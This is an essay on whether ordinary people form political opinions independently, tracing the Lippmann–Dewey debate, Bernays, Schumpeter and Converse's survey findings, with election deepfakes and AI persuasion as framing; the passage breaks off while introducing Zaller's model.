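# Elitism and populism about public opinion: who can think independently, and what that means for AI and manipulation

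## What do elitists and populists disagree about?

Elitists and populists about public opinion disagree about how people form their political beliefs. Elitists think that only a minority forms opinions independently and that most people take theirs from others. Populists think that ordinary people know their own minds at least as well as the educated or the powerful do. The journalist Walter Lippmann and the philosopher John Dewey argued over this in the 1920s, and the question is still unsettled. People's views on it strongly affect how dangerous they think propaganda, targeted advertising and AI systems are, and whether they think anyone may decide what the public gets to see.

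Suppose that two days before a close election, a fake audio clip appears, made with a voice-cloning program, in which a candidate promises a donor that she will cut pensions once she is in office. One official at the country's election authority says that voters will fall for it and wants the platforms to take it down within the hour. Another says that voters can judge for themselves, because the candidate has denied it, people know that campaigns use dirty tricks, and most voters made up their minds weeks ago.

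Two days before Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election, during the official silence period when Slovak media may not discuss the election, a fake recording spread in which the pro-European candidate Michal Šimečka appeared to discuss electoral fraud with a journalist. Šimečka had led in the polls but lost to Robert Fico, and some commentators called it the first election swung by deepfakes (synthetic recordings that imitate a real person). De Nadal and Jančárik (2024) doubt this in *Beyond the deepfake hype*. They argue that Šimečka's lead was probably smaller than it looked, because distrustful Fico supporters were unwilling to talk to pollsters, and that years of pro-Russian campaigning in a country where 18% of people trusted their government had given Fico a receptive audience. They still take the clip seriously, because prominent politicians shared it and it seems to have circulated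 widely on the messaging service Telegram, where outsiders struggle to measure reach. They don't estimate how many votes it changed, and it is hard to see how anyone could now.

Ireland had a similar case in October 2025, when an AI-generated newsreader announced, in a video styled like the national broadcaster RTÉ, that Catherine Connolly had quit the presidential race. The video stayed up for almost 12 hours and was shared nearly 200 times before Meta removed the account behind it, according to The Irish Times' *Meta removes AI video purporting to show Catherine Connolly quitting presidential race* (2025). Connolly won the election. Art O'Leary, who heads Ireland's Electoral Commission, later told a parliamentary committee that tackling such fakes was like "whack-a-mole", according to RTÉ's *Tackling AI deepfakes like 'whack-a-mole'*. Both of the invented officials could cite this episode,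 one for the 12 hours the video stayed up and the other for the number of times it was shared.

The two officials disagree about how people form opinions, who does it better, how strong the technology is, and who may decide what others see. Someone could agree with the worried official about how strong the forgery is and still think that no authority should have the power to remove it.

### Terms

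Populism in this sense differs from the politics of populist parties. In *Populism*, the political scientists Mudde and Rovira Kaltwasser define the party-political kind as a thin ideology, usually attached to a fuller one such as socialism, that divides society into a pure people and a corrupt elite and holds that politics should express the people's general will. Elitists, as they describe them, divide society the same way but consider the people vulgar and dangerous and the elite superior. Both views are about morals and who should rule, whereas populism about opinion is about how people arrive at beliefs.

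The two views overlap. According to Mudde and Rovira Kaltwasser, one of the things populist politicians mean by "the people" is the common people, whose knowledge and dignity they defend against a culture that looks down on them. Still, a person can easily hold either view without the other. A supporter of a populist party may be convinced that most of the country believes whatever it hears on television, and a professor who detests such parties may have concluded from survey data that voters are not easily fooled.

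Elitists think most people form opinions by mirroring, which means holding an opinion because others hold it, without weighing the reasons for it. Someone who opposes a new power station because all her friends do, and can't say why, is mirroring. Someone who believes her doctor about a drug may not be, since she may have good reasons to trust the doctor. Whether an opinion taken from others can still be independent depends on what independence means. It could mean that others did not cause the opinion, that its errors are statistically independent of theirs, or that it responds to reasons.

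Persuasion means changing someone's mind by offering reasons that the person can inspect and reject. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or subverts a person's judgement, for example by deceit or hidden pressure. The Oxford researcher Felix Simon draws a similar distinction in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), as does the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which calls the honest kind "rational persuasion". But *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) uses "persuasion" for any influence aimed at changing a belief or behaviour, including manipulation. A finding that a chatbot is "persuasive" can therefore include the effects of its lies, depending on which definition is used.

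The line is also hard to apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes ways one person might try to change another's plans, such as nagging, exaggerating, making her feel guilty or making her doubt her own judgement. Philosophers have tried to say what these tactics share. If manipulation is hidden influence, nagging doesn't count, because people notice it. If it is trickery, plain peer pressure doesn't count, and if it is pressure, quiet deception doesn't count. If it is any influence that works by something other than reason, then a gruesome anti-smoking photograph counts, and so does dressing up for a job interview. The forged clip is trickery on any sensible account. A campaign advertisement with sad music and a true statistic is much less clear, and in cases like this, elitists tend to see manipulation and populists tend to see a vivid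 argument.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, someone acts paternalistically when they interfere with another person's liberty or autonomy without that person's consent, and only because they believe it will be good for that person. Epistemic paternalism is controlling what people see or hear, without their consent, so that they will believe what is true. A judge practises it, for example, by keeping a defendant's past crimes from the jury to help the jurors reach the right verdict.

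The official who wants the clip taken down is a paternalist if her reason is the good of the voters she would stop from hearing it. But she may instead want to protect third parties, because the lie wrongs the candidate or because misled voters would impose the wrong government on everyone else. In practice her motives are probably mixed.

### The elitist argument

Elitists seldom write their case out in full. In steps, it goes like this:

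1. Most people take their opinions from others.
2. So whoever controls information technology controls what they think.
3. Some people are largely exempt.
4. So those people should decide what the rest may see.

I doubt that many writers would sign all four lines.

 Many would sign two or three, and the lines sound as if each one led to the next. None of them does.

Even if most voters mirror other people's views, they may still choose whom to copy. A woman who takes her view on wages from her trade union and her view on schools from her sister is copying both times, and the owner of a social network controls neither source. Adopting a position because a trusted party, leader or group has taken it is called cue-taking, and it involves a judgement, good or bad, about whom to trust. Copying can even protect people, since someone who believes only what her friends believe will ignore a clip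 that they laugh at. To show that copying lets someone control voters, the elitist must also argue that the sources people copy all depend on the same channel, and that people don't drop a source when it lets them down. Control is also difficult because, according to Simon, getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once you have it.

Control doesn't depend on people copying their opinions from others either. A careful voter could be the one most at risk from the forged clip, because she wants evidence, hears what sounds like evidence, and changes her vote. Her neighbour, who has backed the same party for thirty years because his father did, doesn't listen to it.

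The claim that some people are exempt is no better supported by the claims before it. A technology strong enough to determine what most people think would probably work on professors too, unless something protects them, and the elitist has to say what that is. The essayist and investor Paul Graham thinks, in *The Four Quadrants of Conformism* (2020), that conventional-minded people far outnumber independent-minded ones, and that the difference is mostly a matter of personality. But in a later essay, *How to Think for Yourself* (2020), he concedes that conventional-minded people sincerely feel they make up their own minds, and suspects that the most conventional may be the most confident of their independence. Political extremists, he writes, are "niche conformists", often more influenced by their peers than the average person is. If he is right, feeling independent is very poor evidence of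 being independent, and anyone who claims to be exempt needs other evidence.

Even if some people are hard to influence, it doesn't follow that they should have authority over others. They can still be wrong, and cranks are extremely hard to influence. They can also be independent and correct but out for personal gain. Even a wise and kind censor interferes with people who haven't agreed to it, and that needs its own justification. Taking down a misleading clip also takes it from voters who would have seen through it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this impure paternalism, where the group interfered with is larger than the group protected.

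Graham is an elitist about public opinion, but he doesn't want anyone to manage it. He accepts the first and third lines and rejects the last on practical grounds. He argues that any process for choosing which ideas to ban will make mistakes, and that enforcers compete to be the strictest, so they end up banning more than they should.

### Five positions

Most people who write about the subject fall somewhere near one of five positions, which differ in how much of the argument they accept.

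| Position | Most people mirror | Controlling the technology means controlling opinion | Some people are largely exempt | The exempt should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in experts over the public | Yes | Often | Yes, the experts | Yes, at least on some matters |
| Fear of corporate manipulation | To a degree | Yes | Often an unspoken yes | Divided |
| Trust in the public | No, or not blindly | No | No special group | No |
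| Elites deceive the people | Yes, those still deceived | Yes | Yes, those who see through it | Not the present elite |
| Everyone can be swayed | Yes, experts included | Varies | No | Divided |

People who trust experts over the public are right that specialists know more about subjects like vaccine doses or bond markets. If the public is going to copy somebody, it is better off copying them. Some go much further. Mudde and Rovira Kaltwasser name the philosopher José Ortega y Gasset and the economist Joseph Schumpeter as elitists who would accept only a limited form of democracy. But knowing a subject doesn't make someone immune to influence, and neither knowledge nor immunity would show them what voters want.

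People can fear corporate manipulation without having a low opinion of the public, since a skilled manipulator can fool capable people. In 1958 the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, described advertising's target as a man beset by demons that made him crave silk shirts one day and orange squash another. The present-day equivalent is what the philosopher Luciano Floridi calls "hypersuasion", which *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) describes as influence that is irresistible yet cheap to deploy at scale. Michael Phillips challenged views like Galbraith's in 1997 with a large body of evidence that critics vastly overestimate what advertising can do. Simon rejects the newer fear in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, saying that the nightmare of targeted messages leading an unwitting public to rethink its votes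 isn't even close to happening.

Hugo Mercier is probably the best-known defender of the public's judgement. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he argues that people are rather good at working out whom to trust, that mass persuasion almost never changes opinions much, and that we are too hard to influence rather than too easy. He calls our capacity to weigh sources and arguments before accepting them open vigilance. In DW Akademie's *Disinformation*, the psychologist Sacha Altay similarly compares fears about misinformation with earlier moral panics over new technology. Altay and Acerbi (2023) argue that people see misinformation as a threat because they assume others are gullible.

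Not everyone who doubts the power of propaganda thinks highly of the public, however. The philosopher Dan Williams, in Nautilus' *What Is Misinformation Doing to Us*, says that people mostly look for material that supports how they want to see the world, rather than seeking the truth and getting duped. That makes them hard to manipulate, but it doesn't make them well informed. De Nadal and Jančárik disagree with some researchers who are reassured by the small audience for misinformation, because a small group can have outsized political influence and because the audience in low-trust countries like Slovakia is probably larger than the usual studies suggest.

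The belief that elites deceive the people is common in populist politics. The communication researcher Michael Hameleers ran an experiment with 428 people on messages that blame politicians or the established media for disinforming ordinary citizens. Van Prooijen and colleagues (2022) point out in *Populist Gullibility* that populist leaders themselves regularly spread misinformation and conspiracy theories. But if elites deceive the people, then the people can be deceived. Populists can hold this view consistently if they think ordinary people judge well on the evidence they have and the elite hides the rest. But someone who thinks most citizens go on believing the lie year after year, with the truth freely available, has given up populism about opinion and become an elitist who counts a different group as the elite.

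The remaining view is that nobody is exempt from propaganda. A reviewer in Times Higher Education says many writers on the subject seemed willing to agree that only "the masses" were vulnerable, and calls the French thinker Jacques Ellul a refreshing exception. Ellul's *Propaganda* (1973) ranks intellectuals as virtually the most vulnerable of all, because they take in the most second-hand information that they can't check, feel obliged to have an opinion on every important question, and believe they can judge for themselves. The reviewer also calls him a wild generaliser, and Ellul's reasons suggest that intellectuals are vulnerable but don't measure it.

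The philosopher Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij argues in a book published by Palgrave that because we can't rely on ourselves to become better reasoners, we should accept interference with our inquiries for our own good, even without our consent. He reaches the elitist's conclusion without assuming that a minority of people are exempt from the problem. The obvious objection is that the people who interfere have the same defects as everyone else. A defender could answer that courts handle this with fixed rules of evidence, which bind the judge as well as the jury, but the people who write the rules would have those defects too.

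## Where did the idea of a public that cannot think for itself come from?

Distrust of what most people believe is very old. Plato imagined prisoners in a cave who mistake the shadows on its wall for the real world, and Lippmann quoted the passage at the front of *Public Opinion* (1922). The idea that whoever runs the means of communication supplies the public with its opinions is newer. It took shape between about 1890 and 1930, while governments were extending the vote and cheap newspapers were reaching most households.

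### Crowds and imitation

Accounts of this idea usually start with the French writer Gustave Le Bon's *The Crowd* (1895), which The Online Books Page counts among the seminal works of crowd psychology. Le Bon argues that simply gathering to act together gives people a new psychology. In his view, they act unconsciously, reason badly and can hold only opinions that someone else imposes on them. He thinks this happens to anyone, however clever, and says that "picked assemblies" are no better than other crowds. He gives juries and parliaments their own chapters.

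But his introduction shifts from crowds to "the masses", meaning the popular classes, who were winning the vote, founding unions and demanding shorter working hours. He writes that they are powerful only for destruction and that a small intellectual aristocracy has created every civilisation so far. Voters and union members do most of their thinking at home, so they are mostly not crowds in his first sense, and he gives no good reason for treating them as crowds.

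His evidence is thin too. One example is that people put up with a heavy tax on goods paid in fractions of a farthing but protest at a much lighter one paid in a lump sum. That may well be true, but a shopper who overlooks a fraction of a farthing isn't in a crowd. Le Bon did not call for abolishing parliaments, because he thought sudden reforms did more harm than crowds did. He hoped statesmen who understood crowds could avoid being governed by them too much.

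The French magistrate and sociologist Gabriel Tarde thought people take their ideas from others even outside crowds. In *The Laws of Imitation* (1890), he described social life as the spread of inventions by copying, with people mostly copying those of higher standing. He compared the imitator to a sleepwalker who mistakes ideas suggested by others for his own. In *Opinion and the Crowd* (1901), Tarde disputed Le Bon's claim that the age of crowds had arrived. He thought it was the age of publics, made up of readers who have never met but who read the same newspaper on the same day. In his account, the newspaper gives them topics, and they form opinions by talking about them.

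Tarde's version is more favorable to ordinary people than it sounds, because in it everyone imitates, including inventors, who combine things they have copied. Readers also choose their newspaper and can drop it, so editors and readers have to adapt to each other.

### Lippmann's argument

Lippmann came to the subject through the First World War, when he served as an intelligence officer. According to *Public Opinion at 100*, an article in the American magazine The Bulwark, the British government and press worked together during the war to spread lies, including the story of the German "corpse factories".

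Lippmann's argument starts with how far politics is from people's direct experience. In 1914 some English, French and German people lived on an island that a mail steamer visited every sixty days. When it came in mid-September, they learned that their countries had been at war for six weeks, while they had still been acting as friends. He thinks everyone is in much the same position about most public affairs. The world is too big, complex and fleeting for anyone to know at first hand, so each of us relies on a simpler picture of it, which he calls a pseudo-environment.

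Walter Lippmann argued in *Public Opinion* (1922) that people act on the pictures of the world in their heads, but the consequences happen in the real world. In his best example, US senators read in the *Washington Post* one morning in September 1919 that American marines had landed on the Dalmatian coast under British orders. Republicans who were fighting the League of Nations grew indignant, and the Democratic leader defended the landing as legal. Both sides were soon treating the report as true, though they were debating a resolution to find out whether it was. In fact, the Italian government had asked for the marines.

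Lippmann argued that most of our picture of the world is made of stereotypes. He gave the word its modern meaning, a standard image of a kind of person or event that fills in whatever we didn't look at closely. He cites an experiment at a psychology congress in Göttingen, where a clown burst into the hall, chased by an armed man. They fought, the man fired, and both ran out, all within twenty seconds. The president, who knew that it was staged, asked for written reports. Of the forty people who wrote one, only one got fewer than 20% of the main facts wrong, and thirteen got more than half wrong. Lippmann concludes that they saw their stereotype of a brawl. The figures show that trained observers can be very unreliable, but not that stereotypes caused their mistakes, since they may just have been startled.

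Anyone who controls access to an event can supply the picture of it. In February 1916 some German soldiers found a door open at Fort Douaumont, near Verdun, and captured the few men inside. French headquarters had no idea how the fort had fallen, so it made up a battle for that evening's communiqué. Newspapers inferred that French troops had surrounded the fort. Military writers began to ask why the hungry Germans inside didn't surrender, until the press bureau asked them to drop the subject.

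Lippmann concluded from such cases that propaganda has limits, a point that people who quote him tend to forget. Propaganda in the strict sense needs censorship, because the propagandist has to keep people away from the event. Even an army can't do that for long, because its soldiers go home on leave and talk. Propaganda also takes enormous effort. To reach the whole country in wartime, the American government used 75,000 volunteer speakers, who gave some 755,000 speeches, and Lippmann saw nothing like that in peacetime. He believed the campaign had largely worked, though he had no measurements. He also expected the "manufacture of consent", his phrase for what leaders do to win support, to become far more skilful as psychology advanced, and he accepted that manipulation might be the only quick way to act in an emergency.

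Lippmann's remedy was to give decision-makers better information. Each of the ten federal departments would have an intelligence bureau, staffed by experts with jobs for life, secure funds and the right to see every document. They would report facts to officials and representatives and have no policy of their own. His model was the statistics on infant mortality. He says that infant deaths often fell when a government published the figures, because officials and voters could then see a problem they had been missing. Voters would not have to read the bureaus' reports, since nobody has time. They would judge whether the procedure had been fair and leave the substance to the people responsible. Some writers now hope that chatbots will do for ordinary citizens what these bureaus were meant to do for officials.

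He warned that experts enjoy power like anyone else and would be tempted to appoint themselves censors, passing on only the facts they thought appropriate. He therefore wanted to separate those who investigate from those who decide as completely as possible. This is a sensible precaution, but the experts still choose what to count.

Three years later, in *The Phantom Public*, Lippmann (1925) was gloomier and took the side of people who didn't vote. Only about half of Chicago's eligible voters had voted in the 1923 mayoral election, and about 70% of the nonvoters researchers interviewed didn't claim that anything serious had stopped them. Lippmann wrote that he spent most of his time watching public affairs and still couldn't keep up, and that he had never met anyone, from presidents to professors of political science, who could.

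*The Phantom Public* is famous for saying that the public must be put in its place, so that each of us can live free of "the trampling and the roar of a bewildered herd". The same sentence says that the public should exercise its own powers, which Lippmann took to be mainly supporting or opposing the people who act. A modern publisher's summary calls the book antipopulist and a defence of elitism, which fits its mood. But a few pages before the herd passage, Lippmann criticises writers who believe in an inborn difference between the masterful few and the ignorant many. He says an insider can decide because of his position, "not because he is inherently a better man", and adds that excellent car manufacturers and scientists often talk nonsense about politics. He thinks that experts, like most people, get their picture of politics from others, except on the few matters that their jobs bring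 close to them.

### Dewey's reply

Dewey reviewed *Public Opinion* when it came out and called it "perhaps the most effective indictment of democracy as currently conceived ever penned". In his own book, *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), he agrees with Lippmann that no citizen can judge every question, that government needs experts to find the facts, and that the American public had become too scattered and confused to act as one. In a footnote he acknowledges his debt to Lippmann even where their conclusions differ.

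Dewey rejects the idea that experts could govern well without the public. He says the person who wears the shoe knows best that it pinches and where, even if the shoemaker knows best how to mend it. Experts who live apart from everyone else lose sight of the needs they are supposed to serve and become a class with interests of its own.

Lippmann imagines the head of a steel company and a union leader arguing in front of a neutral chairman about whether steelworkers earn enough to live on. The chairman consults the government's household budgets and finds that one group does and two don't. Both men reject the figures, one as too high and the other as too low, and the chairman refers them to a committee of experts. But a table of prices can't settle by itself what a family needs, and the families might have their own views on that.

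Dewey's other argument is that the public's incompetence may be mostly a product of bad communication. Until open inquiry replaces secrecy, propaganda and ignorance, he says, we can't tell how well ordinary people can judge policy. They only have to judge what other people's research means for their common concerns, and they can learn to do that through education, honest reporting and discussion with their neighbours. Lippmann had similarly written in 1922 that all we know is how people behave in response to an inadequate picture of society, and that nobody can honestly draw conclusions about human nature from that.

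I think Dewey is right about the experts but less convincing about the cure. People notice a shoe that pinches, but nobody feels a national death rate, so experts may have to tell the public about problems like that. Better newspapers and schools also don't give a working parent more time, and lack of time was Lippmann's main complaint.

The exchange between Lippmann and Dewey became known as the "Lippmann–Dewey debate" only after the communication scholar James Carey set the two men against each other in the early 1980s. Nobody at the time had treated it as a great debate. The sociologist Michael Schudson objected in 2008 that this story had turned Lippmann into an anti-democrat, when Lippmann had wanted experts to advise elected representatives, not to replace the voters.

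### Making a business of it

Edward Bernays, a New York "public relations counsel", presented a similar premise to clients. In *Propaganda* (1928), he calls the people who manipulate the habits and opinions of the masses an "invisible government". He thinks society needs one because nobody has time to test every soap or study every policy. He credits Le Bon, Lippmann and others with establishing that a group has mental characteristics of its own. This misreads Lippmann, who thought that only individuals think and rejected the idea of group minds.

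Bernays would sell pianos by promoting music rooms rather than by telling people to buy pianos. He would organize an exhibition of music rooms by well-known decorators, invite a famous violinist and a society leader to the opening, and persuade leading architects to put music rooms in their plans, which lesser architects would copy. Sooner or later a man with a music room will think of buying a piano, and "it will come to him as his own idea".

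This is mirroring used as a sales method, and it probably sold some pianos. But it is weak evidence that a few people control the public mind. Bernays is also proud of a contest for sculptures in Ivory soap, which drew about 500 entries in its first year and more than 4,000 in its fourth, but carving soap for a prize is very different from changing one's politics. He was advertising his own services, so he had good reason to exaggerate. Even so, he admits that the method works only within limits and that an unexpected event can spoil a campaign.

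The economist Joseph Schumpeter built this idea into a theory of democracy. In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942) he argues that people reason well about everyday matters, where they feel the results, and badly about national politics, where one person's opinion changes nothing. A lawyer, for example, reads his brief more carefully than the political claims in his newspaper. Politicians and interest groups can therefore create much of what passes for the will of the people, which Schumpeter calls a manufactured will. He thinks voters are less protected from manipulation than shoppers, because people eventually stop buying a bad cigarette however pretty the girl in the advertisement, but voters can rarely test a policy in the same way. So he defines democracy merely as a system in which leaders compete for votes.

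Schumpeter underestimates how much competition between politicians limits manipulation. Rivals have strong reasons to expose each other's tricks, which makes it harder for any one politician to manufacture the public's will. He grants that nobody can fool all the people forever, but replies that history consists of short runs, and a great deal of damage can happen before the public notices.

### The same premise on the left

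Le Bon feared the labour movement and Schumpeter was a conservative, but the idea also has a left-wing version. The economist Edward Herman and the linguist Noam Chomsky took the title of *Manufacturing Consent* (1988) from Lippmann's phrase. They argue that American news serves the state and big business without a censor, even when journalists are sincere, because it passes through five filters: rich owners, dependence on advertisers, reliance on officials and approved experts for information, organised complaints about unwelcome stories, and anti-communism.

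Herman and Chomsky's best-known evidence is that major American media gave more coverage to one Polish priest, whom the communist security police murdered in 1984, than to a hundred religious victims of violence in Latin American countries within the American sphere of influence. This is good evidence of bias in what the media reported, but it doesn't show whether readers believed the reporting. Researchers have had to measure that in other ways, and Herman and Chomsky themselves say that the system had failed to overcome the public's hostility to wars like Vietnam.

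Chomsky has often quoted Lippmann as wanting a "specialized class" to manage everyone's common interests. Lippmann did write that, but only about a society without institutions and education that report the world well. *Public Opinion* argues throughout for such institutions.

The Welsh critic Raymond Williams, a socialist and the son of a railway signalman, had objected to this way of thinking thirty years earlier. In *Culture and Society* (1958) he writes that there are no masses, only ways of seeing people as masses. We see strangers as masses, but not our relatives, friends and colleagues, and those strangers see us as masses too. He thought the word was useful mainly to people who wanted to govern others or sell them something.

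That is a very good objection to Le Bon, and to Bernays, who counts himself among the people who manipulate the public. It is weaker against Herman and Chomsky, who blame institutions for keeping people uninformed, though their argument still requires many readers to miss what they noticed. It barely applies to Lippmann, who included senators, psychologists and himself among the misled. And it doesn't show that the public thinks for itself, because a condescending view of other people can still be correct.

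## Do ordinary people have political opinions of their own?

Lippmann and Dewey argued about the public before survey research made it possible to ask people what they thought. The best-known attempt to do so is Philip Converse's *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), which used University of Michigan interviews with a national sample of American adults in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Converse concluded that large parts of the electorate had no real opinion on questions that politicians had been fighting over for years. Elitists have relied on his findings ever since, and political scientists still disagree about what they mean.

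### Five levels

In 1956 interviewers asked people what they liked and disliked about the two parties and their presidential candidates, Dwight Eisenhower and Adlai Stevenson. Converse sorted people by the kind of reason they gave.

| Level | How people judged parties and candidates | All adults | Voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideologues | By a broad principle, nearly always liberal against conservative | 2½% | 3½% |
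| Near-ideologues | With the same terms, but in passing or without clearly understanding them | 9% | 12% |
| Group interest | By what they would do for farmers, workers, business and so on | 42% | 45% |
| Nature of the times | By whether they had brought peace or prosperity, or by one narrow policy | 24% | 22% |
| No issue content | By party loyalty, personality or nothing in particular | 22½% | 17½% |

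One man called himself a strong Socialist, because Socialists stood for the working man against the rich and he was a working man. But when the interviewer asked whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, he firmly said yes. Converse thought the man would have answered differently if somebody had told him what good Socialists were supposed to think.

In 1960 the interviewers went back to the same people and asked which party was more conservative and what that meant. About 37% could give no meaning, and only 17% gave one that covered much of the difference. Many of the rest thought it was about spending or saving money, and some seem to have connected "conservative" with conservation.

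The Democrats who crossed over to Eisenhower came disproportionately from the two lowest of Converse's levels, where hardly anyone thought in terms of liberalism and conservatism. The better-informed group-interest Democrats who voted for him had misgivings because they knew he was friendlier to business than Stevenson, but they admired his war record and his honesty. Commentators had mistakenly taken his victories for a swing towards conservatism. Converse thought that commentators make this mistake because they mostly talk politics with people like themselves.

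People might have well-organised opinions without having the vocabulary to describe them. Converse agreed that the vocabulary wouldn't matter if that were so, and he tested the possibility by measuring "constraint", which is how well you can predict a person's other opinions once you know one of them. He compared a national sample in 1958 with that year's candidates for Congress, using correlations, which are 0 when two answers are unrelated and 1 when they match perfectly. The average correlation between domestic issues was 0.53 for the candidates and 0.23 for the public. Between issues and party preference it was 0.39 for the candidates and 0.11 for the public, so knowing which party an ordinary person preferred did very little to help predict what they thought should be done.

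The comparison is a little unfair to the public. The candidates mostly chose between alternatives the interviewer spelled out, while ordinary people had to agree or disagree with statements, one of which lumped together "things like electric power and housing".

Constraint is also a poor measure of independence. Converse says that only a tiny part of any population works out a broad set of political ideas, and that everyone else picks the set up as a package, learning what goes with what and perhaps later why. What goes into a package depends a lot on history. In the 1950s the campaign against alcohol seemed a natural part of small-town Republicanism, but some eighty years earlier it had important allies on the urban left. A voter who thought about each issue separately may therefore have opinions that fit together less well than those of a congressman who took the whole set from his party.

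### Nonattitudes

Converse recognized that some voters might have unusual combinations of opinions that made sense to them, but he reasoned that their answers would at least stay the same from one interview to the next. On a typical question, only about 65% of people took the same side two years later, and 50% would have done so by answering at random. If everyone else was answering at random, only about 30% of people had a settled view, and half of the remaining 70% matched their earlier answer by luck. He estimated that 90% of congressmen would have stayed on the same side, but he inferred this from their votes on bills rather than from repeated interviews.

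Converse then looked at the question about electric power and housing. If some people have a fixed opinion on it and everyone else answers at random, then anyone who changed sides between 1956 and 1958 must be answering at random. Their 1958 and 1960 answers should therefore have a correlation of zero, and the actual figure was 0.004. The people who hadn't changed sides would be a mixture of those with fixed opinions and those who happened to give the same answer twice. Their correlation should be 0.47, and it was 0.49. The other questions fitted this model less well, and Converse thought a few people had really changed their minds on those.

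Political scientists call the random answers nonattitudes, meaning survey answers that people with no settled view make up on the spot. They are weaker evidence for elitism than they appear, because an answer made up on the spot isn't copied from anyone else. Converse checked whether poorly informed people at least followed the better-informed people around them. If they had, social class would have been correlated with party choice about as strongly among the uninformed as among the informed. He found no trace of this among men in his "no issue content" group, though wives tended to vote as their husbands did. The least informed men of the 1950s were apparently not being led by anyone, probably because they paid too little attention to hear what a leader wanted. This is evidence against the view that the uninformed must be the easiest to control.

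Most people did have opinions on some subjects. Converse describes the electorate as made up of "issue publics", each consisting of the people who care about one subject. One person might have firm views on racial policy and none on foreign aid, while his neighbour had the reverse. None of the eight issue publics he sketched included a clear majority of the electorate, and the one for electric power and housing included less than 20%. Among people who belonged to two issue publics, the relationship between opinions on the two subjects was closer to that found among the candidates than to that found among the general public. Opinions about familiar groups of people were also firmer. The public's answers about fair treatment for Black Americans in jobs and housing had a correlation of 0.57 with their answers about school desegregation, compared with 0.31 for the candidates on similar questions.

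### Are the questions to blame?

The main reply to Converse is that he blamed voters for the faults of his questions. In *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, Achen (1975) built a model that allows for vague questions and vague answer categories. Applying it to the earlier findings, Achen attributed nearly all the inconsistency in people's answers to the questions.

Suppose each answer in Converse's surveys is a person's real view plus random noise. The correlation between answers in two interviews is then the share of the variation in answers that comes from real views, multiplied by the correlation between real views at the two dates. If real views had been drifting, answers from 1956 and 1960 would have matched less well than answers only two years apart, but Converse found that they matched just as well. So real views may not have changed at all, and noise may explain all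 the changes in people's answers. In that case, about three-quarters of the variation in answers on electric power and housing would be noise, since the correlation between 1956 and 1958 was 0.24.

The same argument weakens Converse's zero as evidence that people have no opinions. Suppose someone has a mild leaning and, because the question is vague, agrees with it seven times in ten. She is as likely to agree and then disagree (0.7 × 0.3) as to disagree and then agree (0.3 × 0.7). If you know only that she switched, her latest answer therefore doesn't show which way she leans. People with mild leanings would produce a zero just as people with no opinion would.

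In *The Strength of Issues* (2008), Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder averaged each person's answers to many questions on the same broad subject, so that random errors in the answers would tend to cancel out. The averages were much more stable over time than single answers and predicted votes far better. With enough questions, they were almost as stable as party loyalty. If answers to a single question have a correlation of 0.4 with later answers to the same question, an average of ten equally good questions should reach (10 × 0.4) ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.4), or about 0.87.

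This is strong evidence that most people have lasting leanings on the economy or on moral questions, but weaker evidence that they have opinions about particular policies. If a coin lands heads 55 times in 100, a single toss is hard to predict, but the average of a thousand tosses is very predictable. Similarly, someone who mostly guesses but slightly prefers lower taxes would look stable once many of their answers were averaged. A leaning may be enough for choosing between two parties, but it isn't enough to tell a government whether the public supports a particular clause of a housing bill.

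Converse also had some evidence that the questions worked when people cared about the subject. People who had brought up a subject themselves during the interview gave much more stable answers to the standard question on it. Later researchers pointed out that a single question about party loyalty gets answers as stable as the average of 25 questions about issues, which is hard to explain if single questions are always noisy. Studies disagree on whether well-informed people give more stable answers to the same questions. Some find little difference, and others find one, though often not a large one.

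Probably the most convincing account is that people have too many thoughts about politics rather than too few. When interviewers ask the same people the same question a few months apart, typically only about half give the same answer both times. Zaller and Feldman (1992) suggest that most people hold a mixture of considerations, some of which conflict, and answer from whatever is on their mind at the time. A man who thinks that welfare payments are too low and that some people cheat may say on Monday that the government should spend more, and on Thursday, after a story about a fraudster, that it should spend less. Converse had called the idea that people were torn absurd, because it seemed to need a public divided into those with no doubts and those who were perfectly torn. That objection fails if people can be torn to different degrees.

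The dispute continues, and some writers think the answer matters a great deal. According to *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, widespread nonattitudes would make "democracy and learning from survey data impossible". The claim about democracy seems too strong. Voters can vote out a government that has failed them without having a view on every bill, and on most issues the people who care can make themselves heard.

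### More ideology, but not necessarily more independence

Converse's interviews came from a period when the American parties overlapped a great deal. Wattenberg (2019), in *The Changing Nature of Mass Belief Systems*, reexamined decades of later interviews and found that ideological thinking had become far more common. He noticed that earlier coders had counted people as ideologues only if they used words like "liberal" or "big government". They had classified a truck driver interviewed in 2000 as a group-interest voter, even though he wanted lower taxes, a strong military and less meddling abroad, and called himself extremely conservative.

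Wattenberg therefore added a class of "policy ideologues", people who mention at least three distinct policies without using ideological terms. There were almost none at the start of the series. Their numbers rose sharply under Ronald Reagan, and their share of voters has since been roughly six times what it was in the earliest elections he compares. They do nearly as well as the other ideologues on tests of political knowledge, and their opinions are about as consistent. One, a nurse interviewed in 2016, liked the Republicans on military spending and the Democrats on health care and gay marriage, and reasonably called herself a moderate.

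The cut-off of three policies is a judgement call, and for the older surveys Wattenberg had to work from codes instead of people's own words. Still, the coding alone is unlikely to explain a rise this large. He argues that Reagan was the first president in the surveys' history to push for a major change of direction, which gave people more to agree or disagree with. If he is right, part of what Converse attributed to the limits of ordinary minds was a result of what politicians were offering.

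This change supports the populist view only in part. The Niskanen Center's *The American Public's Growing Ideological Sophistication*, a summary of this research, attributes the change to elite messages reaching the public. It also reports Austin Kozlowski's finding that people quickly match their positions to their party's. Americans have more opinions than they did in 1956, but more of those opinions may come from politicians.

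### Who changes their mind?

John Zaller, in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), tried to explain how messages from politicians and the media change people's views. In his model, which develops an idea from the psychologist William McGuire, a message changes people's minds only if they receive it (come across it and understand it) and then accept it. The chance of a change is therefore the chance that they receive the message times the chance that they accept it once they have received it.

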